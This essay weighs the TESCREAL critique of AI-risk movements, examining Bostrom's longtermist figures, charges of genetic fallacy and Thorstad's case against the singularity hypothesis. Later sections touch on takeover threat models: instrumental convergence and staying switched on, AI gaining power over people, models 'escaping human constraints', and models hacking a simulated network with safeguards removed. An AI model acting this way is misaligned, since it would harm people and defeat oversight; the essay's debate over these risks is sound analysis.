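His critics sometimes confuse life-years with lives. Gerard writes of "10^54 hypothetical people", but that figure counts life-years, and the number of people is a hundred times smaller. Torres correctly gives 10^52 lives, as does the science journalist Adam Becker in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). The passage in Dave Karpf's *Book review* is missing the superscript, so the figure there reads as 1052.

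None of these slips affects the argument much, because it depends on Bostrom's assumptions. In what he calls a simplified case, he assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person exists yet. Anyone who thinks we have no duty to bring happy people into existence can reject the second assumption, which removes most of the 10^52 lives from the sum. Becker objects instead that the conclusion depends on tiny probabilities for which there is very little evidence. Nobody could measure a reduction of 10^-20 in the risk of extinction, so a donor couldn't tell it from an equally small increase.

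Brennan says philosophers in these movements mostly treat such arguments as paradoxes and try to find the errors in them. People who work on AI risk usually think the danger is large and close, so they don't need to appeal to a one-in-a-billion chance to justify their work. Bostrom himself reports that estimates of total existential risk this century are typically 10–20%.

But Bostrom's paper draws policy implications instead of posing a puzzle. One is that a moral case exists for treating existential risk reduction as "strictly more important than any other global public good". He also argues that if you saved a billion lives, the indirect effect on existential risk would almost certainly matter more than the lives. He does call his proposed rule, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb at best. Still, Brennan's defence works better for the dust specks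 than for Bostrom. Torres would need to show that somebody has harmed living people because of the sum, and Brennan says that Torres has found little evidence of this.

### The charge of conspiracy theory

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh went further than Brennan in a June 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They wrote that Gebru and Torres had invented a toxic bundle of ideologies and a network of billionaires, universities and charities to promote it. They share some of the criticisms, particularly of the billionaires, but object that the acronym leaves out each philosophy's progressive wing and that condemning all the philosophies makes it harder for the left to think about new technology.

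Hughes has a stake in this because he runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a left-leaning organisation he founded with other transhumanists. He and Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, were still arguing against the acronym two years later on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), a podcast episode that also discussed alternatives to "bourgeois futurism". They have reason to feel left out, since RNZ's *Danyl McLauchlan* (2024), the page for a New Zealand radio interview, describes TESCREAL as "a suite of right-wing ideologies", which fits Thiel much better than Hughes.

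A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the accusation of conspiracy theory was in bad faith. The commenter wrote that cosmism was a stretch, but that the connections between transhumanists, Extropians, singularitarians, rationalists and effective altruists were obvious, and that all five labels fitted both Yudkowsky and Bostrom. It seems right that putting people in a loose category they find unflattering isn't a conspiracy theory. A conspiracy needs secrecy, and Gebru and Torres mostly rely on books, job titles and grants that anyone can look up.

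The complaint about the missing left wing is harder to dismiss, and the philosopher Seth Lazar of the Australian National University makes a similar one. He told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores many other strands in the history of AI. If scholars have seldom engaged with it seriously, he said, it is because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres answered that the term is new, that more people are using it, and that a movement this dangerous is worth getting upset about, but this doesn't address the missing strands. Gebru and Torres could reply that they are explaining the race to build AGI and don't need to describe every transhumanist, but they would then have to claim less about transhumanism as a whole.

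### From the Extropians to effective altruism

The case for grouping the movements is strongest when critics trace particular people from one to the next. Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student, does this for transhumanism and EA in *Effective Altruism* (2023), a University of Antwerp working paper. She calls EA a "Trojan horse" that its leaders and funders used to bring transhumanism into respectable policy.

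By the late 1990s, the Extropians' hostility to government had become an embarrassment to transhumanists who, like Hughes, wanted universities to take them seriously. In a 2002 strategy document, Hughes urged transhumanists to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe and available to everyone. Gleiberman reads this as rebranding, but Hughes could cite the same document to show that transhumanism has had a left wing for decades. The document can't settle the matter, since a sincere social democrat and a clever publicist would have given much the same advice.

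Transhumanists then began to present their aims as charity. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research on ageing, argued that over 100,000 people a day die of causes that rarely kill the young, so a cure for ageing would save more lives than anything else. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom calculated that colonising our part of the universe one second earlier would add more than 10^29 human lives. He concluded that safety matters more than speed, because extinction would lose all those lives. According to Gleiberman, effective altruists took over this argument and renamed it longtermism, and malaria nets were a way to attract people to the movement.

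This history also helps explain how someone can both fear AGI and long for it. Gleiberman quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to AGI wiping us out. In 2025, Soares and Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Gleiberman also cites grants from Open Philanthropy, which gave about $8.3 million to Irina Conboy's research on ageing and nearly $3 million to Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT, which works on mapping the brain. Gleiberman calls brain mapping the first step towards digital minds, though neuroscientists have many other reasons to do it. The grants show that EA's main funder will pay for research that transhumanists like. They don't show that its concern for poor people was a pretext, or that anyone planned the deception that the term "Trojan horse" implies. Gleiberman admits in a footnote that effective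 altruists hold diverse views and says that the paper describes the predominant one, but the footnote cites no survey showing which view predominates.

The movements also have more recent links to AI companies. According to Religion News Service, Altman has said that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

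### Three people and seven labels

In the RNZ interview, the writer Danyl McLauchlan pointed out how different the members are. He said some want to engineer superhumans, while effective altruists generally want to help the poor and are astounded to be described as part of a malevolent eugenics conspiracy.

We can test this on Bostrom and two imaginary people: a donor who pays only for malaria nets, because they save a lot of lives for the money, and an investor who believes in effective accelerationism, or e/acc. That movement began partly as a joke at EA's expense, and its supporters want AI development to go as fast as possible. In the table, "yes" means that a person holds a movement's central belief or has worked within it, and "partly" means that they share some of its ideas or belong to its circle.

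| Movement | Bostrom | Malaria-net donor | Accelerationist investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Yes | No | Yes |
| Extropianism | Partly | No | Partly |
| Singularitarianism | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cosmism | Partly | No | Partly |
| Rationalism | Partly | No | No |
| Effective altruism | Yes | Yes | No |
| Longtermism | Yes | No | Partly |

Some of these judgements are debatable. Bostrom wrote to the Extropians' mailing list but later distanced himself from their politics. He shares Goertzel's hopes for uploading and space but has not joined anything called cosmism. Globaia also gives him four labels, but counts Extropianism and leaves out singularitarianism. He counts as a singularitarian here because he has said that superintelligence will arrive unless some disaster destroys us first. Bostrom founded and now runs the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, so he is still a leader as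 well as an ancestor. The investor gets a "yes" for transhumanism because an early e/acc website said that its writers had "no affinity for biological humans".

The donor and the investor have no label in common and are in the same bundle only because each shares something with Bostrom. Gebru and Torres can fairly say that people like Bostrom carried ideas, and sometimes money, from one movement to another, but his opinions don't establish what the donor wants. Torres's stricter definition of a TESCREAList, someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, excludes the donor. The looser definition, someone with a link to more than one movement, might include the donor for attending a single conference with longtermists.

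The seven labels can also miss people who do a lot to advance AGI. Suppose an investor thinks AI will be the next internet and puts a billion dollars into OpenAI to make a profit. None of the labels applies to this investor, who has nonetheless done more for AGI than thousands of devoted LessWrong readers.

Leaders have far more influence than ordinary members over where a movement's money goes, so a grouping that fits only the leaders can still be useful if it is described as a grouping of leaders. Gerard's description of EA as several movements "in a trenchcoat" fits the table better than the acronym does.

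### The argument over *More Everything Forever*

Becker's book, published in April 2025, revived the dispute. Becker, who has a doctorate in astrophysics, criticizes Kurzweil's predictions, longtermist arithmetic and Musk's plans for Mars as parts of one project. Karpf, a political scientist who also writes about Silicon Valley's ideology, loved the book. He thought Becker had found a way to introduce people to the TESCREAL bundle without exhausting them. When Karpf expands the acronym, he adds effective accelerationism to the usual seven movements, and Torres also counts it as part of the bundle. There is a case for including it, but if movements can be added this easily, the claim that they form one group is hard to test, because almost any technologist with big ideas about the future could be included.

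In *More Everything Forever* (2025), an Effective Altruism Forum response to Becker's book of the same name, Manuel Del Río Rodríguez complains that the chapter on EA says little about malaria nets, cash transfers or personal giving. Ord and MacAskill give away up to 30% and 50% of their incomes, and he writes that leaving this out "feels cheap". He says he is neither a longtermist nor a utilitarian and probably not an effective altruist, so he isn't simply defending his own beliefs. The omission also matters to the claim that the seven movements form one group, because nets and cash transfers are the part of EA that fits that claim worst.

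Becker also says that Ord and MacAskill are out of step with mainstream science on extreme climate change. Commenters on the post traced his evidence to a philosopher's review of MacAskill's book and an article by Torres, which don't establish a scientific consensus. Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at 0.1% over the next century. One commenter guessed that most experts would put the risk of extinction far lower. Another pointed out that an existential catastrophe could also be a collapse from which civilisation never recovered. Apparently nobody has surveyed climate scientists on the question, so neither side can claim their support.

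Brennan had already argued that the dispute about priorities was mostly about facts like these. If you accept Ord's figure and care about the far future, you should take climate change more seriously than most people do, and Brennan suggests even considering a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for one because they think AI and engineered pandemics are more dangerous.

The angriest review came from Milan Ćirković, a transhumanist and astronomer in Belgrade who edited a book on global catastrophic risks with Bostrom in 2008. In *The penalty of Adams* (2026), he calls Becker's book a hostile and "ideologically charged pamphlet". He accuses Becker of contradicting himself by saying that superintelligence is impossible and also demanding regulation to stop companies from building it. But a company can do a lot of damage while trying and failing to build something. Becker's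 example is Altman's hope that a superintelligence will solve global warming, which will remain a problem if the superintelligence never arrives.

Ćirković also mocks Becker for asking what we should want instead of an immortal future in space and answering "I don't know." Brennan similarly objects that Torres has called for a halt to technological innovation without explaining what would happen to premature babies who need ventilators. These are fair questions for anyone who proposes a different future, but a critic can be right that the seven movements form one group without answering them.

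Ćirković makes a better point when he says that Becker is too fixed on California to see that transhumanism exists in many cultures. His own views also fit the bundle awkwardly. He hopes for human enhancement and space settlement and thinks the study of existential risk is essential, yet he calls the idea that advanced AI must exterminate us "unsupported nonsense". Still, he groups people together himself. He uses "transhumanism" for any view on which knowledge can improve the human condition, a far wider category than TESCREAL, and ends by urging "future-positive" thinkers to unite.

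## Whether the source of an idea counts against it

Even if Gebru and Torres are right that the seven movements form one group with roots in eugenics, AI could still be dangerous. Critics use the TESCREAL framing to explain why people pursue or fear AGI, to warn about interests and bias, and sometimes to refute the claim that AI is dangerous. The movements' history is enough to explain people's motives and can help support the warnings, but refuting the claim requires evidence about AI.

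*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares how MIRI, Andreessen and Gebru's institute, DAIR, see technology. It explains their views without trying to refute them. MIRI envisions AI taking over invention and leaving people behind. Andreessen sees technology as the only lasting source of growth, while DAIR stresses its political and social setting. The comparison doesn't show which view is accurate.

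Psychological explanations are more tempting to misuse. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) attributes Yudkowsky's fear to an obsession with death and a modern dread of a "techno-deity". That may be true, but someone obsessed with death can still notice a real danger. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of the book Yudkowsky wrote with Soares, says the only question that matters is whether the book's central claim is correct.

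### The genetic fallacy and guilt by association

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. Guilt by association is the similar mistake of rejecting a claim because disreputable people believe it or something like it.

*Against TESCREALISM*, a Substack essay defending effective altruism, accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy and gives several examples of the faulty reasoning. Someone with no good argument against democracy could invent "Demotism", a category that includes democracy, fascism and communism, and then blame democracy for the deaths caused by the other two. If Peter Thiel gave money to the Red Cross, his faults would not pass to everyone who works there. And if descent from a eugenicist were enough to condemn a movement, it would also condemn a person whose great-great-grandfather was one.

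These examples are a good argument against concluding that an idea is false because of its associations. They are a weaker argument against Gebru and Torres's history, because the movements it describes share people and money, whereas the term "Demotism" exists only to make democracy look bad.

The essay also makes the mistakes it criticizes. Its main target, an article by Dave Troy in the *Washington Spectator*, says that fears of superintelligence come from science fiction and have no empirical support. The essay replies that the arguments come from "lots of smart people thinking about the trajectory of AI", which also appeals to their source. It also objects to the word TESCREAL because the people who use it always seem to be arguing for something "deeply idiotic".

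The essay makes its own case for danger in one sentence, which appeals to instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would want many of the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. It says this shows that almost any goal would lead a superintelligence to wipe out humanity. But that conclusion also depends on how powerful the system is, what limits its goals place on it, and whether anyone can stop it.

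The same principle applies to Gerard. TracingWoodgrains may be right that he turned against the rationalists because he felt rejected, but that motive has no bearing on whether he is right about AI.

### When interests and track records count

Origins do matter when we have to take somebody's word for something. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and its maker announces that it is. The company would say so 90% of the time if the model were dangerous, but because danger is good publicity, it would also say so 80% of the time if it weren't. The odds after the announcement are

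(0.10 × 0.90) : (0.90 × 0.80) = 0.09 : 0.72 = 1 : 8,

or about 11%. If the company raised false alarms only 10% of the time, the same announcement would take you to 50%. A motive to exaggerate can make a warning almost worthless, but it doesn't push the probability below the 10% you started with.

A forecaster's track record also matters. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalls Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That failed prediction is a good reason to give his unsupported forecasts less weight. But, as the review adds, someone can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

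In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from the public, saying it was too dangerous, and gave access to about forty companies. Small (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Too Dangerous*, reports that critics including David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of "regulatory capture", meaning it wanted to bend regulation to its own advantage. Naureckas (2026), in *The AI Mythos*, took up a similar suspicion from Brian Phillips of The Ringer, who wrote that the industry had relied on overwrought claims about its products from the beginning.

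But you can distrust the company and still worry about the model. Bruce Schneier, whom Castor and Gerard mocked for signing the 2023 statement on extinction, did both. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Lie (2026) wrote that technology able to find thousands of exploitable flaws "should not be governed solely by the internal judgment of its creators".

Money can also distort a field without anybody lying. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, told the podcaster Jacob Haimes in October 2025 that when large funders enter a small academic field, everybody suddenly says what the funders want to hear. A big enough donation makes more people care about a cause, whatever its merits. So if the same few donors pay most of the researchers who work on extinction, the number of those researchers is weak evidence that extinction is likely.

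Effective altruists largely paid for Thorstad's Oxford fellowship, and he has a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes from Silicon Valley. He argues that his funders' favourite cause gets too much of their money, which is the opposite of what one would expect from his funding.

### Critics who attack the arguments

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes a premise of the AI doom argument. The singularity hypothesis, as he defines it, is that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's best-known argument that AI could cause human extinction relies on this hypothesis, because a sudden leap in intelligence could let one system take control before anybody could respond. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human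 intelligence, but he doubts that such rapid self-improvement would follow.

Bostrom models the process with a fraction:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort that each further unit of intelligence requires. Bostrom supposes that once the system does its own research, optimisation power grows in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. But Bostrom also supposes that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, so the rate of change is proportional to *I* ÷ (1/*I*), or *I*². Intelligence then becomes infinite in a finite time, which is eighteen months in his example. If it instead doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years.

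Thorstad thinks recalcitrance is more likely to rise, because good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept up their regular doubling between 1971 and 2014 only because research effort grew eighteenfold. Bottlenecks slow progress further. If engineers could speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the rest, the whole process would run at most ten times faster.

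Growth also runs into physical limits, such as heat and the size of atoms, and better hardware doesn't bring a matching gain in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. None of this makes an intelligence explosion impossible. Thorstad concludes that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and that Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers have not supplied it.

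His opponents can answer this kind of criticism. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author argue that a weaker version of the singularity hypothesis is almost as worrying and much easier to defend, and they model mathematically when fast growth could occur. One reader objected that running more copies of an AI researcher isn't like hiring more people, because the copies would share the same blind spots. The co-author replied that copies could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring has to settle for less talented people.

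Thorstad told Haimes that people who add the word "weak" are backing away from what they used to say. He may be right about that, but their retreat doesn't make the weaker claim false.

In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Cremer and Kemp come closer to Gebru and Torres. They criticise a "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk, which combines transhumanism, longtermism and total utilitarianism (the view that we should create as much well-being as possible). They call its supporters an unrepresentative elite, but add that this has no bearing on whether the views are right or wrong. They argue separately against the methods.

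One complaint is that the field's definitions mix up the chance of a disaster with a judgement about what future we should want. Under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the risk of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction.

Cremer and Kemp also object to looking for a single hazard that could kill everyone. This favours speculative dangers such as AI over dangers such as climate change, because people can tell a complete story about a speculative danger without being constrained by data. Climate researchers instead ask how a hazard interacts with people's exposure to it, their vulnerability and their response. The objection weakens the case for confidently ranking AI as the greatest threat, but it doesn't show that the threat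 is small. Cremer and Kemp even fault Ord for recommending research into safe AGI when governments could slow or stop its development.

Cremer and Kemp were insiders too. When they published the first version in 2021, Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge.

People with a stake on the other side can also argue directly. Critics of Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say their work will destroy the world. The three chose to answer Yudkowsky and Soares's book because it came closest to a standard case for AI doom. They have an obvious interest in the answer, so readers should check their evidence as carefully as Anthropic's.

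### Gerard's second premise

Gerard's account of where the idea of AI doom came from can't show that the idea is false, and he doesn't rely on that account alone. Castor and Gerard also claim that in 2023 the technology was "not within a million miles" of taking over the world. They called ChatGPT "a stupendously scaled-up autocomplete" and saw no reason to think that more data would make it think like a person. The history may explain why people believe in AI doom, but the case that they are mistaken depends on this claim about the technology.

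Later evidence has weakened their reasons. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help, and had carried out original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

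METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these estimates.

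The doubled pace weakens Gerard's premise more than it weakens Thorstad's argument. It is a sign of the feedback that the singularity hypothesis needs, but it is one measurement over a short period, and Thorstad never denied that growth could be fast for a while. He also warned Haimes that sceptics embarrass themselves when they say AI will never do something and it does it six months later.

Gerard's more recent case is mainly about money. In 1/200's podcast interview *The AI Scam and the Coming Crash*, he stresses that AI is more a financial story than a technical one, and says that large language models are not a viable industry and that the bubble must burst. In April 2026 he still described his own podcast as "the latest foolishness from the AI bubble". He could be right about the bubble, but a model can break into networks for $168 even if the company behind it loses money.

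A defender of Gerard could fairly say that breaking into a network is far from killing everyone. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result shows that models can do serious damage in the wrong hands, but not that they would choose to or that they could defeat people who were fighting back.

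Thorstad says that if AI doesn't make a sudden leap in intelligence, people who predict extinction must explain how it would gain power over everyone while rivals and governments had time to react. They must also show that hacking, money and persuasion would be enough to destroy humanity or permanently limit its future. This is hard to show, since even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably do neither. He also asks why we should act now if the danger is distant, though METR's findings strengthen the case for acting early.

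### Who worries now

The framing is less useful for explaining who worries about AI in late 2026. In November the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival and that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints. Later that month UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for agreement within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

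Few of the people who worry that AI could threaten human survival can be Extropians, because the worry is so common. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could pose such a threat.

Gebru and Torres could reply that the ideas spread outward from the original groups, and there is good evidence that they did. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* says that the basic story of AI doom took shape on mailing lists and group blogs, mostly between 2005 and 2008, before many more people took an interest. Cremer and Kemp note that the idea of existential risk later reached a report by the UN Secretary-General, and that Boris Johnson cited Ord while he was Britain's prime minister. It is therefore plausible that the ideas spread from Oxford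 to Guterres. Showing that they also spread from there to *Qiushi* would take separate evidence, and many of the people Quinnipiac polled may have got the idea from films, as Castor and Gerard's account of robot stories would suggest.

Even where the ideas did spread this way, that explains how people heard about the danger, not why they found it convincing. Their spread also weakens the suspicion about motives, because the Chinese Communist Party has little to gain from advertising OpenAI's products, though it may welcome a reason to control Chinese AI companies more tightly. The number of worried people doesn't prove them right either, since an idea's popularity is no better a test of its truth than its source is.

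The original groups still stand out for how certain and urgent their fears are. Soares, now MIRI's president, has stopped saving for retirement because he thinks AI could cause human extinction within a decade, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026). A respondent to Quinnipiac's poll can be somewhat concerned and still save for retirement.
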